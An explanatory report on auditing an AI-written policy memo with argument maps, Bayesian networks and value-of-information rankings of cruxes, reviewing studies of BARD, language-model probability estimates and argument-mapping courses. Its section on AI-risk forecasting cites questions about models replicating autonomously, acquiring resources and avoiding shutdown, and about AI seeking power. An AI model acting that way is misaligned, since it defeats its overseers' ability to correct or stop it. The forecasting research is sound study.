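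Explaining away, in which evidence for one cause lowers the probability of another, may be the hardest pattern for unaided reasoners. Nicholson and colleagues use the example of Sam, a swimmer who takes a drug test at the Olympics. Before any test, the probability that a competitor is cheating is 2.33%. For Sam, a positive first sample raises this to 32.41%, and a positive second sample raises it to 95.79%. Her doctor then confirms that she was taking a permitted medicine that can trigger a positive result, and the probability falls to 49.24%. A map could show the medicine as an objection to the step from the tests to her guilt, but not that it lowers the probability of guilt to about 50%.

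The network mainly leaves out the reasoning in words. The 0.85 in the memo's table has to cover several points from the argument map: whether the reported faults cause a fifth of repeat incidents, whether the number of AI systems will triple, and whether the developers who comply are the careful ones. Two officials could both write 0.85 for different reasons, or write different numbers without knowing which of these points they disagree about. The premise about cost is missing because the network gives a prediction of B, not a judgement of whether B is worth having.

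The numbers also look more exact than they are. Nobody measured the 0.8 or the 0.85. Few people could tell 0.85 from 0.72 by introspection, yet using 0.72 instead would make the probability of B 0.496 and reverse the recommendation. Adding detail doesn't necessarily help, since each extra true-or-false parent doubles the number of rows to fill in. A conclusion with ten parents needs 1,024 probabilities, unless the official can assume that the causes work separately, like the rain and the traffic, and derive most of the table from one number per cause.

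The remedy is to keep both diagrams. The map records why the official chose 0.85, and the network shows what that probability implies and how much it could change before the decision would change. The network can also be used to estimate the value of information, which is how much answering one of the open questions would be worth.

### Trials of the BARD software

Most of the evidence on whether networks help ordinary people reason comes from one programme, CREATE. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded four academic teams under it to find better ways for analysts to weigh evidence. One team built BARD (Bayesian ARgumentation via Delphi), a web application that leads beginners through choosing variables, drawing arrows, filling in the tables, testing scenarios and writing a report. Delphi is a group method in which members first answer alone and anonymously,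 then see one another's work and revise their own.

Cruz and colleagues tested a version without the group features in a laboratory, where 59 people worked over two days on three problems with many interacting pieces of evidence. The 29 people with the software earned about 48% of the available marks, and the 30 who had a blank Word document and general advice on probability earned 32%. The effect size was 0.85 by Glass's Δ, which divides the difference between the averages by the spread of scores in the control group. The gap was wider on questions that asked directly for a probability, at 48% against 20%, with an effect size of 1.62. The software group had 3.5 hours of training and the control group had 1.5, so some of the advantage may have come from the extra teaching.

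Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, tested the full system. They randomly assigned 256 people to work either in one of 25 teams using BARD or alone with Google's office software (58 people). Over five weeks, participants worked on three problems. The BARD teams scored higher on all three, with effect sizes of 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4, and averaged 41% of the marks, compared with 17% for people working alone. The researchers had taught the control group pen-and-paper methods that could, in principle, solve every problem exactly. Markers could tell the two groups' reports apart by their layout, so the researchers disguised 30 reports as coming from the other group and found no sign that layout affected the scores.

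These are very large effects, but they are hard to attribute to networks alone because the trial compared teams with individuals, and no group worked together without BARD. Korb and colleagues think it highly unlikely that groups using Google's software could have outperformed the BARD groups on these problems. The laboratory trial supports this view to some extent, because people working alone also improved. In the team trial, about half the participants in each condition dropped out, leaving 21 teams and 23 individuals in the analysis of the last problem. The BARD researchers also ran both trials themselves and chose problems that suited their method. IARPA had planned an independent test of all four CREATE systems, but so many unpaid volunteers left that the test stopped early without usable results.

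A more important limit for someone auditing a memo is that the problems in the team trial stated the probabilities. Participants had to work out how the variables were connected, and the software did the calculations. Korb and colleagues compare a network to a calculator, which combines numbers correctly if people enter the right ones. The trials are good evidence that BARD works when the probabilities are supplied. But the minister's official would have to estimate figures such as 0.8 and 0.7, and no one has tested whether BARD helps people do that.

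### Networks built by language models

The official could ask a language model for the arrows, the probabilities or both. Researchers have mostly tested this by hiding parts of networks that human experts have published and asking a model to restore the missing parts.

Language models can draw the arrows of small, familiar networks but make more errors on larger ones. In *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 the names, descriptions and distributions of the variables and asked for the whole graph. They then counted the corrections it needed, meaning arrows to add, remove or reverse. The graph for Asia, a textbook network about lung disease with eight variables, needed none. The graph for Hailfinder, a weather network with 56 variables, needed 77 on average, while a graph with no arrows would have needed only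 66. On a recent Covid network that the model was less likely to have seen in training, o3 needed 45 corrections, while a standard algorithm with 100 data points and no language model needed 29. Some models did better than o3 on particular networks, but none was best on all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, needed 14 corrections on a hospital-monitoring network where o3 needed 42. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2024) had earlier found the same decline with size in *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models*, and warned that models had already seen some of the famous test networks.

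The memo's network has only three nodes, so its size isn't a problem. A more likely problem is a missing arrow, such as one from the shared cause that makes C and F hold together. *ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this. A model lists the factors that bear on a question and proposes hidden causes that several of them share, then a network computes the answer. The paper reports that the resulting probabilities are more reliable than those the model gives when asked directly.

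For *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025), Nafar, Venable and colleagues gave models the structure of 80 published networks, in fields from healthcare to finance, and asked for every probability in their tables. Most models came closer to the published figures than a uniform guess, which makes every outcome equally likely. This is a weak test, and the researchers say that passing it does not qualify a model for safety-critical work. They recommend treating the model's figure as a first estimate and correcting it with data, even a small amount. In their tests, a model's estimates combined with three data points did better than 30 data points alone.

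The official can make this correction by hand. The official first decides how many observations the model's estimate should count as, say ten. An estimate of 0.8 for C then counts as eight imaginary developers who comply and two who don't. Next, the official looks up ten real firms that faced a similar rule and finds that five complied. In the combined sample, 13 out of 20 comply, so the probability of C falls to 0.65. This lowers the probability of B from 0.569 to about 0.505, which leaves a very weak case for the rule.

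Giving a model more time to think doesn't seem to improve its probability estimates. Nafar and colleagues found that the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. Those models are now old, but *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) also found that extra reasoning didn't always help, although larger models gave better estimates. Another approach is to ask many times and combine the answers. In *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026), the user draws the network, a panel of simulated respondents estimates each probability, and the program discards the extremes and averages the rest. This should reduce random variation, though respondents played by the same model probably share its mistakes.

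Having the right arrows in a network may matter more than having exact probabilities. *ProbMedTOD* (2026) describes a medical network whose probabilities linking diseases to symptoms had an average error of 0.38, only slightly better than the 0.41 from the better of two random methods. Yet on one set of cases the network put the correct disease among its top five 73% of the time, compared with 10% for a random ranking. When the researchers replaced parts of the network with the correct versions, fixing the structure helped most. However, ranking diseases requires less accurate probabilities than the minister's decision does, because the order can be right even when every probability is wrong.

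An official who can't check a model's probabilities against data can still check whether they are consistent with one another. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven recent models for the probability of an event and, in separate conversations, for the probabilities needed to calculate it. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated figures by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro remained inconsistent when Potash reworded the questions. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a related failure. When two models revised a probability after new evidence, they mostly gave a lower figure than their own earlier estimates implied.

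These gaps are useful because they tend to accompany errors. For each of the seven models, direct answers that were far from the model's own sum were 2.2 to 4.8 times as inaccurate as answers that were close to it. Suppose the model that wrote the memo directly gives B a probability of 0.7, but its answers about C, F and the four cases add up to 0.569. That gap would fall in Potash's inconsistent group, and the official should trust neither figure yet. The sum was usually closer to the truth for Gemini, but for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answer had the smaller average error. A model's numbers can also agree and still be wrong, for example if it overestimates how many developers would comply and uses that estimate everywhere.

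## What makes a premise a crux, and how are cruxes ranked?

B has a probability of 0.569 in the official's network, just enough for the minister to adopt the rule. Suppose the official has time to investigate one premise before the decision. The memo lists U first, but almost nobody doubts that many serious incidents go unreported, so investigating U would probably change nothing. It makes more sense to choose the premise whose investigation is most likely to change the recommendation.

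### Double crux

*Double Crux* (Sabien, 2017) describes a technique that the Center for Applied Rationality teaches for two people who disagree. They look for a second statement that they also disagree about, where whoever turned out to be wrong about it would give up their original position. In Sabien's example, one person thinks middle-school students should wear uniforms and the other doesn't. They might find that their disagreement depends on whether uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. They can then look for evidence on that point. If the second statement is too vague to check, they look for a crux of that crux, and continue until they reach something they can research.

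Sabien counts finding a double crux as progress even before anyone settles it, because both people now agree on what would settle their disagreement. Suppose an adviser gives F, the premise that the agency would act on the reports, a probability of 0.9, a treasury official gives it 0.4, and they accept every other number in the memo's network. The adviser's probability for B is then 0.68 and the official's is 0.40, so the adviser would adopt the rule and the official would reject it. If they learned that F was true, they would both put B at 0.74, and if they learned it was false, at 0.17.

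An auditor reading a model's memo has no second person to negotiate with, but "What would change your mind?" is still often a better question than "What are your reasons?", because people give reasons they could give up without changing their view. Sabien describes fidgeting while someone spends ten minutes proving a side point that could never have changed your mind.

Sabien sums up the technique by saying that if the crux is true, so is the original claim, and if the crux is false, the claim is false too. Taken literally, this would make the two statements equivalent, although uniforms might be a good idea for some other reason, such as cost. It is safer to say that a crux would change a particular person's conclusion given everything else that person believes. A premise can then be a crux for one person and not for another, and it can stop being a crux when someone learns something new.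 (Research on language models sometimes uses the word for a point on which a model's separate runs disagree, and there is a benchmark for cruxes called CruxBench.)

### Premises that would overturn the recommendation

With a network, the official can test for this by setting a premise to false and recalculating. If F is false, the probability of B falls to 0.17, and if C is false, it falls to 0.225. Both are below 0.5, so the minister would reject the rule in either case.

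The official left U out of the network because it seemed settled. Suppose the official now gives U a probability of 0.98, and gives B a probability of only 0.05 if U is false, since a reporting rule can't do much if developers already report nearly everything. The other figures stay the same because they already average over the small chance that U is false. The minister would also reject the rule if U were false, so all three premises are load-bearing.

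Intelligence analysts use a related practice called the key assumptions check. They list the stated and unstated assumptions behind a judgment, then ask how confident they are in each and what could make it fail. This is a good way to find the premises a conclusion depends on, including ones like the memo's missing premise about cost. But a long memo may have a dozen such premises, and an official who can check only one or two still has to decide which to check.

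A crux also has to be an open question. U would damage the argument more than F or C if it were false, but the official is already almost certain that U is true.

### The value of information

There are two common ways to calculate how much the answer to a question is worth. The simpler one to apply, because it needs only probabilities, is to work out how much uncertainty the answer would remove on average. Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. For a yes-or-no question whose probability of "yes" is *p*, the entropy is:

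H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. The value of information is the entropy of the conclusion now, minus its expected entropy once the answer about the premise is in:

Value = H(*p*) − [*q* × H(*p*₁) + (1 − *q*) × H(*p*₀)]

Here *p* is the current probability of the conclusion and *q* is the probability that the premise is true. The conclusion's probability becomes *p*₁ if the premise turns out to be true and *p*₀ if it turns out false. The entropy of B is now 0.986 bits. It would be 0.827 bits if F were known to be true and 0.658 if F were known to be false, for a weighted average of 0.776. Learning whether F is true would therefore reduce the entropy by 0.21 bits on average. The same calculation gives 0.09 bits for C.

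*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure for forecasting questions and also expresses it as a percentage of the maximum, which is what someone would gain by learning whether the conclusion is true. F is worth 21% of the maximum and C is worth 9%.

Bits don't measure what is at stake in a decision, so the official can instead calculate how much learning the answer would raise the expected payoff. Suppose the minister gets +1 for adopting the rule when B holds, −1 for adopting it when B doesn't, and 0 for not adopting it. Adopting the rule now has an expected payoff of 0.569 − 0.431 = 0.138. If the official finds that F is true, the minister still adopts the rule, so the answer doesn't change the decision. If F is false, adopting the rule would have an expected payoff of 0.17 − 0.83 = −0.66, so the minister rejects it and avoids that loss. F has a 0.3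 chance of being false, so learning the answer is worth 0.3 × 0.66 = 0.198.

| Premise | Probability | B if it is true | B if it is false | Value in bits | Value in payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F: the agency would get faults fixed | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.198 |
| C: most developers would comply | 0.8 | 0.655 | 0.225 | 0.09 | 0.110 |
| U: many incidents go unreported | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.018 |

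The official should therefore investigate F first. Checking U is worth less than a tenth as much, although learning that U is false would be the worst news of the three. Checking it might still be worth five minutes if the answer is already in a database.

Knowing both answers is worth 0.254, less than the sum of their separate values (0.198 + 0.110 = 0.308), so the official shouldn't rank the premises once and then work down the list. If F turns out to be false, checking C is pointless because B would be unlikely either way. If F turns out to be true, checking C is still worth 0.08.

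The ranking is also only as reliable as the probabilities behind it. An official who put F at 0.9 instead of 0.7 would get 0.066 for F and 0.090 for C, and should start with C. Two sensible people could easily differ by that much about a government agency.

The two measures can rank premises differently when the stakes change. Suppose the minister loses only 0.1 by adopting the rule in vain. Adopting it is then worthwhile whenever B has more than about a 9% chance of being true, which it has even if F or C is false. Learning whether F is true still provides 0.21 bits, but it has no value to the minister, who would adopt the rule either way. U becomes the only one of the three premises that could change the decision. Payoffs are the better guide when someone has a specific choice to make, while bits are more useful when nobody has agreed on the stakes or when several decisions will depend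 on the same belief.

### Hard cases

These tests work on the memo's argument because it is a single chain of linked premises. Suppose the memo also appealed to the public's right to know, and the minister thought that either this right or a fall in incidents would be enough to justify the rule. Then no single premise would be a crux, because if one reason failed, the other would still justify the rule. An official who tested the premises one at a time would wrongly conclude that nothing could change the recommendation, when losing both reasons would change it.

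Sabien notes that someone may have something like eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough, and advises saying so and moving on. An auditor can go further by removing premises in groups, although even ten premises make 45 pairs to test. The argument map shortens the search because the auditor can remove one premise from each separate line to the conclusion.

Some premises matter only in combination. Suppose the reports will be usable only if developers and the agency choose the same one of two technical formats, and each is equally likely to choose either. Learning either choice alone leaves the chance of a match at 0.5, so it provides 0 bits of information about whether the formats match, while learning both provides 1 bit. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that most of the highest-value questions combine several conditions in this way. Of the 25 questions about AI alignment that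 they drew from interviews with experts, ten combined two themes, usually with "and".

A crux for the model may not be one for the reader. The model recommended the rule because of B, so F should matter a great deal to it. But a minister who has promised parliament a reporting rule will introduce one regardless of F, and may care only about how to design it. Conversely, the treasury may dispute only whether the benefit is worth the cost, which the model took for granted. An official deciding whether to follow the advice should look for the reader's cruxes, while the model's own cruxes are more useful for predicting what it will recommend next time.

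The figure of 0.198 assumes that the official learns for certain whether F is true before deciding, but nobody can observe how the agency handles the reports before there are any. More realistically, the official could look at how the agency has handled past complaints. If that inquiry would give the right answer about F 80% of the time, whether F is true or false, it is worth 0.091. That is less than half the value of knowing F for certain, and slightly less than the value of knowing C for certain. So if the official can settle C by telephoning the twenty largest developers, C is the better premise to check first.

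The minister could also adopt the rule for a year, which would provide evidence about F, and then review it. This only works if the decision is easy to reverse.

### Cruxes in the dispute over AI risk

Forecasts about the distant future have the same problem on a larger scale. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Since they could not wait until 2100 to find out, the participants looked for questions whose answers would mostly be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts the most.

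In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement. The 11 sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters (generalists with an excellent record on short-term forecasts). Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and gave forecasts on 33 possible cruxes. For each crux, they estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did.

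The groups hardly converged. The concerned group's median forecast went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, an argument the sceptics hadn't made.

The cruxes were also fairly weak. For the median participant, the best question on the list was worth 5.3% of the maximum value of information in the concerned group and 9.5% in the sceptical group. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with someone who puts the risk at 25% and has a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%. The expected gain is small because the forecast changes a lot only in the less likely case. The memo's F is a much better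 crux, at 21%, partly because the memo is an invented example.

The researchers also measured how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between two people, which they call the value of discrimination. One of the strongest questions was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic 1%. For a typical pair of one concerned participant and one sceptic, the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

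Part of the explanation is that someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because that alone would put today's forecast above 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute also suggests that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would greatly reduce the disagreement, since they would already disagree less if one could. This seems too strong, because Rosenberg and colleagues themselves describe an imaginary pair, Alice at 1% and Bob at 40%, who both think extinction is very likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so finding out would remove nearly all of their disagreement. The adviser and the treasury official are in the same position with F.

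Unlike Alice and Bob, the two groups of real participants had only one thing in common among their five best questions, the opinions of people they trusted. The concerned group mostly wanted to know about progress in alignment research and signs of misaligned AI, while the sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and actual cases of AI seeking power. Much of the disagreement was also about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Questions that resolve by 2030 can do little to settle that part of the disagreement.

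The most informative near-term question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their estimate of the risk had halved, and the sceptics' was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. These questions are informative because people who changed their minds would presumably have learned something important, but they aren't premises in anyone's argument. An auditor who ranks questions only by value of information may end up with a list of questions about other people's opinions. Such a list might be fine for deciding what to believe, but it doesn't show which step of the reasoning is weak.

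Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published a journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis*. Small changes of mind seem to be common in projects of this kind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had done joint research with their opponents. In about 34% of the answers, the scholars described a change in beliefs. In 24% they described none, and in 41% they said it was complicated.

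### Asking experts for better questions

Asking for cruxes more systematically may make good ones easier to find. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewers first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked for an event that would raise that probability a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening by a given year, often 2030. They repeated this question for later years. The result was a "conditional tree", a simple Bayesian network in which each event changes the probability of the outcome. A question-writing team that included the interviewers turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions.

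Eight superforecasters then rated 13 of these questions, and seven of the eight also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The most informative question, about whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and governments would fail to respond effectively, scored 6.3% of the maximum, while a popular question about language models playing chess scored zero.

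The direction of this result is believable, since people who try to write informative questions should do better than people who write popular ones. The figure of nine is much less certain. The sample was only eight people, and the top-rated question for 2030 owed much of its rating to one strongly positive opinion. The same forecasters had also helped cut the 75 questions to a shortlist, which probably favoured the interview questions. However, two of those were picked at random from the bottom half, and the early ratings only weakly predicted the later ones.

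It can even be unclear which way an answer should move people. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was surprised that the experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely after a "warning shot", a harmful incident that reveals the danger, as without one. Such an incident might be a sign that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that concerned participants in the earlier project had expected a series of warning shots to lower the risk. But that project had asked two versions of a question about escalating warning shots, and the concerned group's median forecasts showed a lower risk in only one. If the warning shots happened, the median was 17% in that version and 37% in the other, compared with about 23% in both if they didn't.

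An official could face the same ambiguity with the memo. News that a developer had hidden a serious incident would make U more certain and C less so, and it isn't obvious whether B should go up or down. The official has to decide this before calculating the value of the question, and should write down the reason next to the number.

Both studies also depend on people's predictions of how they would change their minds. Most of the near-term questions resolve in 2030, when the researchers can check whether the forecasters update as much as they expected to.

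## Does argument mapping make people better at judging arguments?

An official who maps the five-sentence memo, builds a network for it and ranks its premises could easily spend a day doing so. That might be worthwhile if mapping improves the official's judgment. The claim that it does could mean any of four things: that a course in mapping makes students better at reasoning in general, that drawing a map of an argument helps people judge that argument, that reading a map someone else drew helps them judge it, or that groups and professionals who use maps reach better conclusions.

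Most of the evidence is about courses in argument mapping. A good result for courses wouldn't prove the other claims, because students usually take the final test on written questions, without maps. Their scores reflect what they learned over a semester, which may be quite different from what a map does for someone judging a single argument.

### Courses in argument mapping

The best-known results come from the University of Melbourne. In *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning* (2004), van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming report testing 232 students before and after a 12-week introductory course. The students had two lectures and a tutorial each week, worked through graded exercises in the Reason!Able software, and got written feedback from tutors who each taught 16 to 19 people. Almost every exercise involved building or changing an argument map.

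The average score on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which has 34 multiple-choice questions, rose from 18.8 to 22.4. The researchers divided this rise by 4.46, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of scores among American college students, and got a gain of 0.80 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.94. That gain would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 79th percentile.

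The study had no control group, and first-year students improve at reasoning whatever they study. Van Gelder and colleagues estimated from earlier research that their students would have gained about 0.3 without the course, so they attributed the remaining gain of about 0.5 to it. This correction is reasonable but rough, because it assumes that their students would have improved at the same rate as students at other universities, in some cases decades earlier.

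*Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?* (Álvarez Ortiz, 2007), a master's thesis that van Gelder supervised, pooled 119 findings from 52 studies and converted each to a gain per semester.

| Type of course | Findings | Average gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking in philosophy departments, with a lot of mapping practice | 7 | 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| Critical thinking in philosophy departments, with mapping | 10 | 0.68 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
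| Critical thinking in philosophy departments, without mapping | 16 | 0.34 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Critical thinking in other departments | 5 | 0.40 | 0.08 to 0.71 |
| Philosophy without lessons in critical thinking | 6 | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.39 |
| Other subjects without lessons in critical thinking | 55 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.17 |

The first two rows overlap, because the seven findings with a lot of practice appear to be among the ten with mapping. Even so, students in philosophy departments that used mapping gained twice as much as those in departments that taught critical thinking without it. This is probably the best evidence that mapping adds something to ordinary teaching.

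The table still compares different classes, with different teachers, students and workloads. Each result is one group's change between two tests, and students weren't randomly assigned to the courses. The thesis also gives a reason to suspect that differences in teaching affected the results. Two of the philosophy courses did much better than the others. One taught logic, and the other used the Keller Plan, in which students work at their own pace and must master each unit before starting the next. Without these two courses, the average for philosophy falls from 0.26 to 0.19. Álvarez Ortiz concluded that the way a course was taught seemed to matter more than its subject. Mapping courses could likewise do well because their designers write good exercises, rather than because of the mapping itself.

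A much larger meta-analysis from 2015 pooled 341 effects from studies of all kinds of critical-thinking teaching and found an average of 0.30. Those effects came from experiments and quasi-experiments, which normally compare students with others who did not get the teaching, whereas the 0.80 for mapping includes whatever the Melbourne students would have gained without the course. It is fairer to compare 0.5 for mapping with 0.3 for critical-thinking teaching in general. That is a much smaller advantage, and unusually hard-working students or good tutors could account for it.

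A later estimate, in van Gelder's *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015), is more favourable. He pooled 26 before-and-after studies of one-semester mapping courses, many of them unpublished, and found an average gain of about 0.7, rising to 0.85 in the 15 courses with the most intensive mapping. He subtracted only 0.11 for the improvement students normally make at college, a figure from Álvarez Ortiz's thesis, and so put the benefit of mapping at 0.6 to 0.7. That subtraction may be too small for first-year students, who make the biggest gains according to several specialists cited in the thesis. Subtracting 0.3 instead of 0.1 changes the estimated benefit more than most other details of these studies do.

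Van Gelder acknowledged that, as of 2015, nobody had run the standard experiment for settling the question, which would randomly assign a large number of students to two courses that differed only in whether they used maps. He mentioned that doctors believed for centuries that they could see the benefits of bleeding their patients.

### Maps, practice or good teaching?

The Melbourne researchers thought the gain came from more than the diagrams. They had built the course on the psychologist Anders Ericsson's theory that people become experts through long, carefully designed practice with feedback. The software recorded every click, so they could check whether students who practised more improved more. The 124 students with usable records spent an average of ten hours in the program, and the correlation between hours and gain was 0.31.

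This only weakly supports the theory, because differences in practice time account for just under a tenth of the variation in gains. Students also chose how much to practise, and those who cared most about the course may have practised more, listened more closely in tutorials and tried harder on the final test.

In a 2006 blog post, *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains in critical thinking skills?*, van Gelder complained that outsiders who tested his method kept leaving out a crucial ingredient and then, predictably, failed to get the same results. He considered lots of practice the most important ingredient. He may well be right, but if mapping does little without practice, it matters how much students would gain from practice alone, which the Melbourne data can't show.

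There are also doubts about the California test. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, point out that scores on its different questions don't agree very well and that its two forms share some questions, word for word or with trivial changes. Students who took one form in March and the other in June may have recognized some. In recent studies that gave students both this test and logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, the effects on the LSAT questions were a third as large. The incentives at Melbourne could also have added to the gain. The better of a student's two scores counted for 5% of the course grade, and the 2003 class took the second test as part of the final exam, when they had presumably been revising.

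Cullen and colleagues avoided several of these problems in a study at Princeton. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from published philosophy papers. The control group was 56 other first-years, mainly students who had been interested in the seminar but hadn't got a place. Both groups took LSAT logical reasoning questions at the start and end of the semester. The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the control group answered 0.5 more. The reported effect size was 0.71, with a confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04.

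This figure can't be compared directly with Melbourne's 0.80 because the two are on different scales. The 0.71 is the difference between the groups' improvements divided by the spread of those improvements, while van Gelder and colleagues divided by the spread of scores, which is wider. On the Melbourne scale, the Princeton advantage is about 0.5. The seminar students also started lower, at 15.9 correct answers against 17.4, and people with low first scores tend to rise on a second test by chance. After adjusting for this, Cullen and colleagues put the advantage at 1.5 questions, or a little under 0.4 on the Melbourne scale. That is still a useful gain on a demanding test that doesn't involve drawing maps.

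The researchers also compared essays, which are closer to an auditor's work. Fifteen seminar students and 44 students from a large philosophy lecture course read the same texts and wrote on the same topics, and a grader who didn't know who wrote each essay marked them all. The seminar students' essays were better, with an effect size of 0.87. The gap was widest on how well the writer understood the arguments, where the seminar students averaged 7.5 and the lecture students 5.8.

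However, the seminar students had much more than maps. Each class had only 15 students, with three instructors who walked around helping them. Students spent 5.5 hours a week on problem sets and could revise their maps after getting comments. The control group had the normal Princeton curriculum and no special training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the diagrams and how much from intensive teaching focused on arguments.

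A smaller trial in Ireland comes closer to separating the two. Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2011), in *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping*, divided 81 psychology students into three groups. One learned argument mapping for eight weeks, another learned to write hierarchical outlines, in which supporting points are indented under the point they support, and the control group learned neither. Compared with the control group, the mapping group scored higher afterward in evaluation and inductive reasoning, and the outlining group in analysis and inductive reasoning.

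Evaluation is the skill an auditor most needs, but this result isn't good evidence that mapping improves it more than outlining does. A difference from the control group can be significant for one method and not for the other even if the two methods work equally well. When the researchers compared mapping directly with outlining, they found no significant difference on any skill. Mapping might still be somewhat better, because the trial was small. With around 27 students in each group, it had less than an even chance of detecting a real difference of half a standard deviation. The same team's next trial didn't test outlining. *An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2012) compared an online mapping course with no instruction.

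In 2011 and 2012, the Melbourne Critical Thinking Project tested whether mapping courses could produce dramatic improvements when combined with other proven teaching techniques. Van der Brugge, who later helped run the Princeton study, reports in her doctoral thesis, *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking* (2018), that the results were mixed and that problems with the project's method made them hard to interpret. She thinks the case for mapping is clearer than for any other method, but that mapping probably works as an aid to teaching. This fits how the Melbourne course was meant to work. A tutor can see from a map exactly where a student has misunderstood an argument, and the student can compare the map with a model answer. Such mistakes are harder to see in an essay, which makes it harder to give useful comments.

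If van der Brugge is right, someone who works alone and shows the map to nobody may lose much of the benefit.

More recent studies have not made the answer much more certain. Chang, Lin and Hwang (2025), in *Charting the field*, reviewed 45 studies of argument visualization in higher education. Of these, 34 were quasi-experiments, which generally means that the researchers did not assign students to groups at random, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. Nine judged success by the maps students produced, which favours students who have practised mapping. Chang, Lin and Hwang conclude that these tools are likely to be effective in limited, controlled teaching settings, but that inconsistent methods and small samples make it hard to generalize further. They did not pool the effects, so they could not estimate the average benefit.

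### Reading a map, or drawing one

An official who asks a model for a map along with its memo is relying on a different claim, that a finished map helps the person who reads it. *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) tested this claim in two experiments and a more active exercise in a third.

In the first, 131 students spent ten minutes studying 30 statements for and against the claim that computers can think. The researchers randomly assigned each student to read the statements as ordinary text or as an argument map. They then took the materials away and asked for the reason or objection that went with various statements. In the lecture hall, map readers scored 8.0 out of 28 on average and text readers scored 5.8. Students who worked alone in a booth did worse overall, but map readers again scored about two points higher than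 text readers.

The students then took a comprehension test, deciding whether each of 12 statements supported or opposed the main claim. The links in an argument map show this information, yet the map readers did no better than the text readers. In the lecture hall, the map readers averaged 6.6 correct answers and the text readers 7.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Guessing every answer would give an average of six.

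The second experiment, with 286 students and a different topic, tested whether the benefit to memory lasted. Immediately after studying 30 statements, map readers scored 10.8 out of 24 and text readers 7.8. With 50 statements, map readers scored 6.5 and text readers 5.3. Among the 199 students who returned a week later, the scores of map and text readers did not differ significantly. The researchers had expected maps to help more with larger arguments, since these are harder to hold in mind, but the average advantage was smaller with 50 statements.

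These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes a map will make an argument clear at a glance. They are less discouraging for an auditor, because the students had to answer from memory, while an official can consult the map when judging the memo. The students had also been reading prose for years but were new to maps, with only a lecture as preparation. Dwyer and colleagues suggest that more training might have improved comprehension.

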